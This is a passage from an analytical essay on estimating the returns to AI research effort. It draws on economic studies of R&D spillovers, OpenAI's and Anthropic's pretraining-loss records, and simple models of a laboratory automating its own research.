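For the laboratory and the language group, the numerator is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.37. The squared shares add up to 0.30 for the laboratory and 0.66 for the language group, so the denominator is √(0.30 × 0.66) ≈ 0.445 and the weight is 0.83. For the vision group, the numerator is only 0.15 and the denominator is the same, so the weight is 0.34.

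Jaffe's formula can't give the absolute size of the weights, so a closeness of 0.83 doesn't mean that the laboratory can use 83% of the language group's research. Economists usually need the weights to be right only relative to each other, because they put the logarithm of the pool into a regression, where multiplying every weight by ten changes only the constant. An estimator who adds outside research to a laboratory's own research needs the absolute size too.

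The formula also assumes that knowledge passes only between people working in the same field. That would have undervalued the image researchers who developed residual connections, which every Transformer now uses. A later variant, the Mahalanobis measure, treats two fields as close if the same firms often patent in both. If that closeness were 0.5 between language models and image recognition, and zero between all other pairs of fields, the numerator of the vision group's fraction would rise from 0.15 to 0.315, and the group's weight would double to 0.71.

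Jaffe found that firms' research was more productive when other firms working on similar technologies did more research. But this outside research also reduced the profits and market value of firms that did little research themselves. Outside research can apparently help and hurt a firm at the same time, so a regression that includes only one pool of it measures a mixture of the two effects.

### Separating spillovers from lost sales

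Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the benefits of other firms' research from the harm it does through competition. They calculated two pools of outside research for each firm, both weighting other firms' research stocks by cosine similarity. One pool measures similarity in patents, and the other measures similarity in how sales are divided among industries. A firm should gain from another's research if they share technology but not customers, and lose if they sell the same products using different technology. The data covered 705 listed American firms from the early 1980s to 2001.

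Similar firms can also do well at the same time for reasons unrelated to spillovers. A surge in demand for electronics would raise both research and sales at many electronics firms, and in a regression this could look like firms learning from each other. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research. When a state makes research cheaper, firms with inventors there do more of it. If technologically similar firms elsewhere then improve, a spillover is a more convincing explanation than a shared surge in demand.

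Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 firms. They write the tax part of the cost of research as

(1 − credit rate − tax rate) / (1 − tax rate)

At a 35% tax rate, a 5% credit cuts the cost by nearly 8%. Firms often have inventors in several states, so a change in one state's credit affects some firms more than others.

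Their regressions provide the exponents in Griliches's model. A 1% rise in a firm's own research stock raises its output by 0.015%, and a 1% rise in its technology pool raises it by 0.231%. A 1% rise in the research of product rivals lowers its market value by 0.086%, half of which they assume to be lost output. The median firm's annual sales are 2.345 times its research stock, so the returns to an extra dollar of research are

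Private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 14%

Social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 58%

The private return includes sales taken from rivals, while the social return leaves those out and adds the benefits to other firms. The same calculation with the 2013 estimates gives a private return of 21% and a social return of 55%. All four figures assume that firms are alike in size and in their links to each other, though they plainly differ in both. The finding that useful spillovers outweigh lost sales is more secure than the exact ratio.

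The estimates imply a spillover weight of about 0.16, meaning that a dollar of research in the pool adds about 0.16 times as much to a firm's output as a dollar of the firm's own research. A 1% increase in the pool has about 15 times the effect of a 1% increase in the firm's own stock, but the average pool is 94 times as large as the average stock. Using medians instead of averages gives a weight of only 0.01. The four-to-one ratio is not a spillover weight because the social return adds up small benefits to many firms, while a weight measures the benefit to one.

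Neither number can be carried over to AI, because the estimates describe listed companies that are mostly tiny compared with the research around them, and a few large AI laboratories are in a very different position. For a laboratory whose own stock was a tenth of its pool, the same exponents would give a weight of 1.5, making a dollar of other people's research worth more to it than a dollar of its own. Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' research has lower social returns because these firms work more in technological niches. That pattern may hold in AI, so a small AI company with a narrow speciality may also deserve a low weight.

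### Research that helps a firm learn

In Jaffe's study, the firms that suffered most from their neighbours' research did little research of their own. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, offer a reason why such firms would gain less from outside work. Absorptive capacity is their term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows, and cite an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned Pascal.

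In symbols, their model amounts to

Z = M + h(M) × (θS + T)

Z is the knowledge a firm can use, M is its own research, S is its competitors' research, and θ (theta) is the share of S that leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, mainly from universities and government laboratories. The function h is the firm's absorptive capacity, which ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with M. If h is zero, the firm gets nothing from the published literature.

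This is hard to test because nobody can observe h. Cohen and Levinthal looked at research spending instead, using data on 1,719 business units of 318 American companies in the mid-1970s and a survey of research managers. If a firm's own research helps it learn, firms should do more research where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb. Their earlier paper, *Innovation and Learning* (1989), used regressions and found that the ease and character of learning affected how spending responded to outside knowledge and to leaks. That fits the theory, but it is only indirect evidence about what firms learned, because the regressions measured spending.

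The argument seems right for AI, so the weight on academic research depends on who is using it. Moonshot could use Muon in a large model because it had the staff and compute to find out why the original version failed at scale. A company that only rented models could have read the same code and gained nothing from it. Cohen and Levinthal also expected university research to be harder to absorb than suppliers' research, because it is less targeted to the firm's needs.

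The weight on outside research can also rise as the laboratories using it grow. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 frontier researchers grow 2.3-fold in a year while 100,000 outsiders, with a weight of 0.05, grow by 20%. If the larger laboratory staff could absorb more outside research, and the weight rose to 0.06, the outsiders' contribution would grow from 5,000 to 7,200 instead of 6,000. With software efficiency tripling, r would be 2.4 rather than 3.4.

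### Weights for AI laboratories

For an AI laboratory, a usable research stock could follow

K(t) = (1 − δ) K(t − 1) + R(t) + sum over outside groups j of w_j(t − L_j) × R_j(t − L_j)

R(t) is the laboratory's own research in year t, and R_j is the research of outside group j. L_j is the number of years before the group's work reaches the laboratory, and w_j is the weight on work done at that time. The returns to research effort are then

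r = g_A / g_K

where g_A and g_K are the log growth rates of software efficiency and of the stock. This matches the definition of r, which concerns doublings of cumulative research.

Patents are a poor basis for the weights. Muon first appeared as a blog post with code, and the closed laboratories keep many of their methods secret. Epoch AI discusses spillovers between laboratories and doubts that they could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, but it doesn't assign them a weight. Weights could instead be based on citations, adopted methods or staff moves.

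Citations are the easiest data to collect, and Griliches proposed using cross-references between patents to measure technological distance. An estimator could calculate what share of the references in a laboratory's technical reports goes to each outside group. But people also cite papers to be polite, to describe a benchmark or to explain which methods they rejected. The bigger problem is that a laboratory that stops publishing also stops citing. OpenAI's GPT-4 report didn't describe the training method, so its references can't show where that method came from. Citations also favour groups that publish, so they would give universities a large share and closed rivals almost none.

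Counting adopted methods comes closer to measuring spillovers, because a method used in a finished model has certainly reached the lab. But like catalogues such as Barnett's, the count can cover only models that their developers have described.

Staff moves can be counted even for laboratories that publish nothing, but it is easy to count the researchers' work twice. After the former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, a series for Anthropic would already include all their later work, so the spillover is the earlier OpenAI research they could draw on, including research by colleagues who stayed behind. A plain count of hires would also give universities too much weight, because new graduates bring less knowledge of earlier research than senior researchers do.

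An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Staff numbers grow 2.3-fold a year at a laboratory and its closed rivals, 1.8-fold at companies that release open models, and 10% at universities. The three kinds of evidence give these groups the following shares of outside research.

| Outside group | Citations | Adopted methods | Staff moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rivals | 10% | 30% | 60% |
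| Open-model companies | 20% | 45% | 15% |
| Universities | 70% | 25% | 25% |
| Growth of outside research | 1.36-fold | 1.78-fold | 1.93-fold |

These shares give only the pool's make-up, so the estimator must still decide how large the pool is relative to the laboratory's own research. The next table gives r for three pool sizes, assuming that software efficiency triples each year and that there is no discounting or delay. Counting only the laboratory's staff would give an r of 1.3.

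| Outside contribution | Citations | Adopted methods | Staff moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the laboratory's own | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Equal to the laboratory's own | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Three times the laboratory's own | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The kind of evidence hardly affects r if the pool is small, but if the pool is large, citations give a much higher r because they put most of the weight on the slowest-growing group. Adopted methods and staff moves give nearly the same r in a large pool, even though they favor different companies, because those companies all grow fast.

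Adopted methods can also help set the size of the pool. If outsiders supplied a share q of the useful methods, and the average method took the same effort inside and outside the frontier laboratories, outsiders contributed q/(1 − q) times as much as the laboratories did. The number of outsiders doesn't affect their total contribution, because doubling the number halves the weight on each. An estimate would then require knowing how fast the number of AI researchers has grown, but not whether it is 50,000 or 200,000.

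The value of q is very uncertain. Everyone outside Google, DeepMind and OpenAI supplied 78% of the methods in Barnett's catalogue, which puts their contribution at 3.5 times that of the three laboratories. But they supplied about 3% of the gain in training efficiency if the Transformer is credited to Google or OpenAI alone, which puts their contribution at 0.03 times that of the laboratories. With 100 outsiders for every frontier researcher, the weight on each outsider would be 0.035 by the first measure or 0.0003 by the second. These weights differ by a factor of more than 100, though both come from data about real models.

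### Discounting, delay and changing weights

If research has always grown at a constant rate, its stock grows at that rate too, whatever the discount rate. A narrow series with steady growth therefore gives the same r with or without discounting. In a broad series that combines groups growing at different rates, a higher discount rate reduces the slow-growing groups' share of the stock, because more of their work is old.

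The next table uses the example with 1,000 frontier researchers and 100,000 outsiders weighted at 0.05, and assumes both groups have always grown at their current rates.

| Share of the stock lost each year (δ) | r with no delay | r if outside work arrives two years late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 0.15 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 (only current research counts) | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The discount rate matters more than the delay here. With no discounting, outsiders make up 94% of the stock, compared with 83% of current research, because they have been working in large numbers for much longer.

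A high discount rate is hard to justify in an estimate of r. Suppose the discount rate δ is 0.15 and r is 4.3. If everyone stopped doing research, the stock would fall by 15% in a year, and the predicted efficiency of AI software would halve. But developers could still train models with the methods they already had. Firms' private knowledge loses value when rivals copy it, but r concerns how much compute a model needs, and copying doesn't change that. When Lucking and colleagues connect their results to the kind of growth equation Jones proposed, they similarly assume that knowledge depreciates very little at the level of the whole economy.

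Discounting makes more sense for outside ideas that a laboratory hasn't used yet. An unused paper on improving the LSTM probably lost most of its value when the Transformer arrived. An estimator could discount each idea only until a laboratory adopts it, but would need to know when that happened.

The delay also differs between channels. Epoch AI notes that a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. If the inventor first held the paper back for six months, as Google DeepMind reportedly does with some of its work, the total delay would be nine months. That delay reduces the measured contribution of universities growing by 10% a year by only 7%, but it reduces that of a rival growing 2.3-fold a year by 46%, because so much of the rival's research is recent.

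Weights also change over time. Lucking and colleagues found that the effect of the technology pool on productivity was almost constant from 1985 to 2015, apart from a small rise in the late 1990s. The effect has probably been less stable in AI research, because the leading laboratories have published much less since 2023. A change in the weight affects the growth of input just as a change in headcount does. If outside staff grow by 20% while the weight on their new work falls by 20%, their yearly contribution shrinks by 4%.

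The formula dates each weight by when the research was done, because a laboratory can still use what it learned from papers it has already read. Suppose δ is 0.15 and the weight falls from 0.05 to 0.04 in one year because outsiders can no longer see current training recipes. Applying the new weight to everything outsiders have ever done would make the usable stock grow by only 7%, and r would rise from 4.3 to 15. Applying it only to new research gives growth of 23% and an r of 5.3.

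### Whether anyone could estimate the weights

The tax method would be hard to repeat for AI laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so a change in that state's tax credit would affect all three at once. Shared shocks are also unusually large in AI. When a better chip arrives, every laboratory runs more experiments and improves its models. A regression could easily attribute one laboratory's progress to another's research when both had bought the same chips. The release of ChatGPT similarly affected hiring and investment across laboratories.

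American export controls are closer to what the method requires, because they made research more expensive in China without directly raising costs in the United States. In principle, one could test whether American laboratories that relied heavily on Chinese papers then improved more slowly than the others. But nobody could isolate the effect of a few missing Chinese papers, because the controls are a single policy, their effect depends on smuggling and rented computers, and American laboratories were expanding their own compute throughout.

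Similarity is also an unreliable guide to whether one laboratory uses another's research. DeepSeek and OpenAI both work mainly on large language models, so Jaffe's formula would put them close together. Yet OpenAI's open-weight models don't use DeepSeek's more compact memory for attention. Two laboratories with exactly the same mix of work would get the highest possible weight, 1, even though they might have made the same discoveries and have nothing to teach each other. Cohen and Levinthal argue similarly that colleagues within a firm need enough shared knowledge to understand each other but learn more if they don't all know the same things. The most useful outside group may be one whose work overlaps only partly with the laboratory's.

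Sales lost to rivals are less of a difficulty here than in the economists' work. A rival's research can take a laboratory's customers, but it doesn't make the laboratory's training methods less efficient. An estimator who measures output as software efficiency can therefore mostly ignore lost sales, while one who used revenue or market value would need the second pool.

The worst problem is that there are too few observations. Griliches considered giving each industry's research its own variable in a regression, so that the data could determine the weights. He rejected the idea because he would have had at most 20 years of data on about 20 industries, too little to estimate 20 separate research variables in each industry's equation. There is far less data on AI. Four laboratories require 12 weights, since each can learn from the other three and the flow may differ in each direction. Adding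 a university group and an open-source group as sources for each laboratory brings the total to 20. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations on four laboratories, and these didn't include a yearly measure of each laboratory's software efficiency, which any such regression would need.

Griliches suggested using far fewer weights by sorting other research into three groups: the immediate neighbourhood, related fields and everything else. For a frontier laboratory, the immediate neighbourhood might be other developers of large language models, and related fields might include academics who work on training methods and architectures. Most other AI research would get a weight near zero. Whoever estimates r would still have to choose the three weights, but could easily try different values and report how much r changes.

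## Matching the researchers counted to the progress explained

Anthropic's research gets only partial weight in an input series for OpenAI, but it should count in full in a series meant to explain the best software anywhere. Anyone estimating r therefore has to decide whose progress to explain before choosing which researchers to count. But estimators have often taken software efficiency growth from one set of organisations and staff growth from another.

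### Three kinds of progress

"Software progress" can mean growth in the best efficiency any developer has reached, growth in one laboratory's own efficiency, or catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute followers need to match an old frontier capability. The list of researchers to count is different for each meaning.

| Progress to explain | Researchers to count | Common mismatch | Effect on r |
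|---|---|---|---|
| Best efficiency anywhere | Staff of every laboratory competing for the lead, plus outsiders by weight | Counting only the laboratory that grew fastest | Too low |
| One laboratory's efficiency | Its own staff, plus rivals and outsiders as far as their ideas reach it | Using the whole field's rate of progress | Too high if the laboratory improved more slowly than the field, too low if faster |
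| Followers' efficiency at an old capability | Followers' staff, plus the frontier researchers whose methods or models they use | Dividing catch-up progress by the growth of frontier staff | Usually too high |

Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for OpenAI, 0.96, has the mismatch in the middle row because it uses the threefold yearly software improvement assumed for the whole field. If OpenAI's own software had improved only twofold a year, r would be 0.6, and if it had improved fivefold, r would be 1.4.

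The best efficiency at any laboratory is hard to explain because the leader changes. Suppose laboratory A starts with an efficiency of 4 and doubles it every year, while laboratory B starts at 1 and quadruples it every year. B catches up after two years and then leads. The best efficiency therefore doubles each year for two years and quadruples each year after that, although neither laboratory's growth rate has changed. If staff everywhere grow 2.3-fold a year, r appears to jump from 0.8 to 1.7.

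Something similar may have happened to the best scores on Epoch AI's capability index, whose growth roughly doubled in 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead. The index measures capability, not efficiency, but estimates of r face the same problem. Dividing the frontier's growth by OpenAI's staff growth would match OpenAI's staff mostly to OpenAI's progress at first and to Anthropic's later.

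### The assumption of equal software

Most estimates of software progress pool models from many developers. The 2024 study behind the threefold figure treated software quality as a function of the date alone, so OpenAI, xAI and a university were all supposed to have equally good software on any given day. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the measured rate. He simplifies the study's equation by leaving out model size:

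ln L = constant − b ln D − b h t

L is the model's prediction error, D is the amount of training text, t is the date, and h is the yearly growth in how efficiently developers use text. A regression estimates how much error falls with more text (b) and with time (bh). Dividing bh by b gives h.

A problem arises if developers with better software systematically use more or less text or compute than others. In a hypothetical example, laboratory A is twice as efficient as laboratory B but has a quarter of the compute.

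| | Efficiency | Compute | Efficiency × compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, this year | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B, this year | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A, next year | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B, next year | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Software improves twofold a year at both laboratories. But an estimator who can't see the efficiency column compares A with B and concludes that four times the compute produces only B's modest advantage. The next year, A gains the same advantage with no extra compute, so the estimator reports fourfold progress. If both laboratories also quadrupled their compute each year, the estimate would rise to sixteenfold.

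The bias reverses if the laboratory with more compute also has the better software. If B were twice as efficient as A, the estimator would overstate the contribution of compute and yield only 1.6-fold progress. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company with much better software may not need to spend as much to stay ahead.

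Whitfill simulated the effect using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. When software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, the regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year. When the correlation was −0.5, the estimate was 93%. These estimates depend on how much software quality varies between developers, which he had to assume.

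The ninefold figure comes from comparing two estimates of b. Experiments that hold the training method fixed and vary only the data give about 0.37, while the 2024 study's regression gave about 0.04. Since b is in the denominator, correcting it would divide the rate of progress by about nine. If the correction applied to the whole threefold rate, progress would be 13% a year, and the r of 1.3 from a frontier staff count would fall to about 0.15. An r that low would rule out accelerating progress under almost any boundary for which researchers count.

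Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it probably overstates the problem. The 2024 study attributed its low value of b to the scale of the models in its dataset, and the two estimates could differ for many other reasons. Simpler comparisons also suggest progress much faster than 13% a year. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released five years later and trained with about the same compute. The newer model did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, which suggests two- to fivefold progress a year. Both models come from OpenAI, so differences between laboratories can't explain the gap, though distillation might explain part of it.

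Software quality varies between models on a given date. In September 2026, the AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. Quality varies even among one company's models. After adjusting for date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

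Pooling creates a separate problem for deciding which researchers to count, because a pooled rate describes the average developer in the sample. The matching input would be everyone who contributed to the sampled models, including people at the small companies and universities that trained many of them. Even if the regression is unbiased, dividing the pooled rate by the growth of frontier staff attributes the whole sample's progress to frontier hiring alone.

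### Why catch-up progress looks so fast

Late in 2025, Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed for a fixed capability was falling. He chose a level of capability, found the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measured the slope of the decline. As Epoch AI summarises his results, the median estimate was 16-fold a year and his overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

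Dividing the logarithm of 20-fold progress by the logarithm of 2.3-fold growth in frontier staff gives an r of 3.6, and the ends of Scher's range give 0.8 and 6.4. But these values mostly measure how cheaply others can repeat what the frontier has done. This helps predict when many developers will be able to afford a dangerous capability, but is much less informative about how quickly a leading laboratory can move beyond its own best model.

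In the data used by Mertens and colleagues, estimates of progress vary widely with the measure and the developers included. Their regression put shared progress at about 3.5-fold a year. They also tracked the size of the smallest training run that reached a modest score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. From January 2023, that size fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Because the data end in March 2025, it fell at least sixfold a year in the first case and 60-fold a year in the second.

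Part of the difference comes from comparing the first model to reach a score with the later model that reached it using the least compute. The first developer wanted a good model and had no particular reason to minimize compute. Later there are hundreds of models to choose from, and if some are 41 times as efficient as others, picking the most efficient will show a large gain even if typical software hasn't improved. The measured rate of progress therefore depends partly on how many models were released.

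Differences between developers can also look like progress over time. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, efficiency would improve about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI already had more efficient software than xAI when Grok 4 came out.

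Distillation adds a gain that may not be available at the frontier. If the largest run so far used 10^25 operations, distillation can help a smaller run match the resulting model, but it doesn't help another run of 10^25 operations surpass it. Suppose a laboratory improves its methods threefold in a year, and a follower copies them and saves another factor of four by distilling. Catch-up progress is then twelvefold. The follower's staff may have contributed little to either factor, so a series that included only them would leave out most of the research responsible.

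### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until recently, nobody outside the frontier laboratories could follow one laboratory's software progress over several years. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. The evaluation group METR then analysed the trend, and on 4 December Anthropic released its own loss curve.

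Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that a model's loss on a text is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that came next, then averaging the results. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its loss would be (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3, or 1.03. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.8.

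OpenAI measured 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The faster rate lowers perplexity by about 14% a year, compared with 2% before.

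It would be a mistake to put that sevenfold change into the formula for r, which needs the growth of software efficiency. Loss also falls when a laboratory simply uses more compute. To separate the two, write X for the part of the loss that better training could remove, A for software efficiency and C for training compute. If X follows the usual scaling curve with exponent b, then

X = a(AC)^(−b)

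and the growth rate of efficiency is

g_A = g_X/b − g_C

where g_X is the log rate at which X falls and g_C is the log growth rate of training compute. OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, and Raschka would have liked to see the same plot with training compute there.

The missing numbers matter a great deal. In the table, loss falls by 0.156 over a year, b is 0.1, and the number of staff grows 2.3-fold. The other inputs are invented.

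| Removable loss at the start | Growth in training compute | Growth in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 10.5-fold | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 2.1-fold | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 0.4 |

A flat stretch of the curve is just as ambiguous. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress during that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger. But if OpenAI reached GPT-4's loss with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, its pretraining software became ten times as efficient while the curve stayed flat.

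It is also unclear when the research behind a given year's progress was done. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, in much the same way. If this is right, dividing 2026's progress by 2026's growth in staff would greatly overestimate r, and the same calculation for 2024 or 2025 would underestimate it. An estimate should cover the whole period and use cumulative research.

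Some of the apparent acceleration could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If the same code is split into 90 tokens instead of 100, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss per token of 1.11 instead of 1.00. That artificial rise would cancel five years of progress at the earlier rate, so the true trend before 2026 might have been steeper than it looks. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

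Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that for open-weight models it made little difference whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. This is reassuring, though OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more than the developers of those models did.

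### What pretraining loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer warns about a limitation of the company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. As Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

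Ivanov estimated how much progress the measure misses. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight scores rose 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (52%, range 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. He isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

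The proportion has probably changed over time at OpenAI. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely falling. An r based on loss would not have reflected any of that acceleration.

If loss is the output, the input should be pretraining research alone, not the work of the whole company. Suppose total staff grow 2.3-fold a year but the pretraining group grows only 1.5-fold, because most new recruits work on reinforcement learning. If pretraining efficiency grows threefold a year, r is 1.3 when calculated with the whole staff and 2.7 with the pretraining group. Counting everyone would therefore make r too low, because the people wrongly included are the fast-growing part of the staff.

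### A matched series for one laboratory

A laboratory could measure its own efficiency much better than outsiders can. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations, and in 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25. The company's scaling curve for its 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the efficiency gain is 3.3-fold.

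Part of that gain exists only because the company used more compute, since some methods help more in larger runs. Davidson therefore proposes also training a model with the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. With staff growing 2.3-fold, r is 1.4 by the usual measure and 1.1 at constant compute. The lower figure is the relevant one for a forecast in which software improves on a fixed stock of computers.

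Such experiments would also deal with Whitfill's criticism. Using one company's models removes differences between developers, but the company still chooses how much compute to use, and may scale up just when its methods improve. OpenAI seems to have done this in 2026, if gw is right. Only a test that changes the methods while holding compute fixed can reliably separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute.

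To measure the input, the company would need yearly figures for research staff by stage of training, excluding sales and product staff, and for the compute each group used for experiments. It would also have to count the data it bought and the work of AI systems. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks growth in research labour, helped by better AI, has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. If AI doubled the effective labour of a workforce that grew 2.3-fold in the same year, labour input would grow 4.6-fold, and threefold software progress would imply an r of 0.7 instead of 1.3.

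Some of the research behind OpenAI's progress happens outside the company. In the experiments by Patel and Han, public model recipes and public text together improved efficiency about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, or 1.9-fold a year. A company that did no research and only adopted each year's public methods and data could have improved at roughly that rate. For a company whose measured progress was threefold a year, public work could account for more than half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. That share is probably too high, because the experiments used small models and frontier companies wrote some of the public recipes. But it is enough to show that a series of researcher counts for one laboratory should include researchers it doesn't employ.

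Much of the data for a matched series probably already exists inside the companies. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would show competitors where the company stood. Both companies apparently expect rivals to learn something from their internal results, which is a reason to give rivals' research some weight even in a series for a single laboratory.

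## What the boundary implies when one laboratory automates research

Published values of r come mostly from years in which research groups grew by hiring people. If one laboratory automates its research with AI, its research labour will grow with its own software, while staff numbers elsewhere keep growing at their old rates. A broad boundary often gives a higher r than a narrow one, and a higher r alone suggests faster acceleration. But a broad boundary also implies that much useful research happens in places the laboratory hasn't automated, which can more than cancel the effect of the higher r.

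The derivations that show this are illustrations with invented shares. They leave out experiment compute, which would lower every result if it stopped growing.

### When inside and outside research multiply each other

Let L_in be the research labour inside the laboratory, L_out the research labour everywhere else, and E the total research input. Suppose that

E = L_in^s × L_out^(1 − s)

The exponent s, between 0 and 1, is the percentage by which E rises when inside labour rises by 1%. Each kind of research makes the other more productive, and in that loose sense they are complements. Total input grows at s g_in + (1 − s) g_out, so the field-wide value is

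r = g_A / (s g_in + (1 − s) g_out)

Now let the laboratory automate. Its labour rises in proportion to its software efficiency, A, while L_out stays where it was. E is then proportional to A^s, and the Jones equation gives a growth rate proportional to

A^(sλ − β)

Progress accelerates only if sλ is larger than β, so s × r, not r alone, must exceed 1. This product is the laboratory's own value of r, written r_lab.

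Suppose software improves threefold a year (g_A = 1.10), the laboratory's staff grows 2.3-fold (g_in = 0.83), the number of outside researchers grows by 20% (g_out = 0.18), and s is 0.5. The field-wide r is then 1.10 / 0.505, or about 2.2, but r_lab is only about 1.1. Counting only the laboratory's staff would give an estimate of 1.10 / 0.83, or about 1.3.

That narrow estimate is too high, and not only for these numbers. Multiply the field-wide formula by s, then divide the top and bottom by s:

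r_lab = g_A / (g_in + ((1 − s)/s) g_out)

The narrow estimate is g_A / g_in. If outside input was growing, the extra term in the denominator is positive, so r_lab is smaller than the narrow estimate. The two are equal only if outside input was flat. The narrow estimate attributes progress to the laboratory's staff that growing outside research helped produce, and the laboratory can't reproduce that help by automating its own staff.

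The more outside research matters, the further apart the two values get.

| s | Field-wide r | r_lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

With these growth rates, the laboratory falls below the threshold when s is under 0.4, even though the field-wide r is then at its most impressive. Automation could still speed things up a good deal. If outsiders kept growing by 20% a year, software progress would settle at the rate

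g_A = r (1 − s) g_out / (1 − s r)

If s is 0.25, the log rate would be 2.2, which means ninefold progress a year instead of today's threefold. Progress would not keep accelerating beyond that rate.

Forethought's published forecast models a single developer that automates its own research, but its r began as an estimate for everyone who published on deep learning in computer vision. If outside research complements the developer's own, the forecast's median r of 1.2 implies acceleration only when s is above 0.83.

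### When inside research can replace outside research

The alternative is to add the two kinds of research together, with a spillover weight w on outside work:

E = L_in + w L_out

A 1% rise in inside labour now raises E by 1% times the laboratory's share of the total, L_in / (L_in + w L_out). Progress accelerates if that share times r is above 1. Unlike s, the share rises as the laboratory automates. Once automated labour is far larger than outsiders' contribution, E is nearly proportional to A, and the broad r applies in full.

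Suppose inside and outside work each supply half of the total at the start. As before, the field-wide r is 2.2 and the laboratory's own r begins at 1.1.

| Inside labour, compared with the start | r_lab if the two multiply | r_lab if they add |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 100-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

A laboratory that supplied only a sixth of the total, like the frontier staff in the earlier invented count, would start at about 0.6 and pass 1 once its labour roughly doubled.

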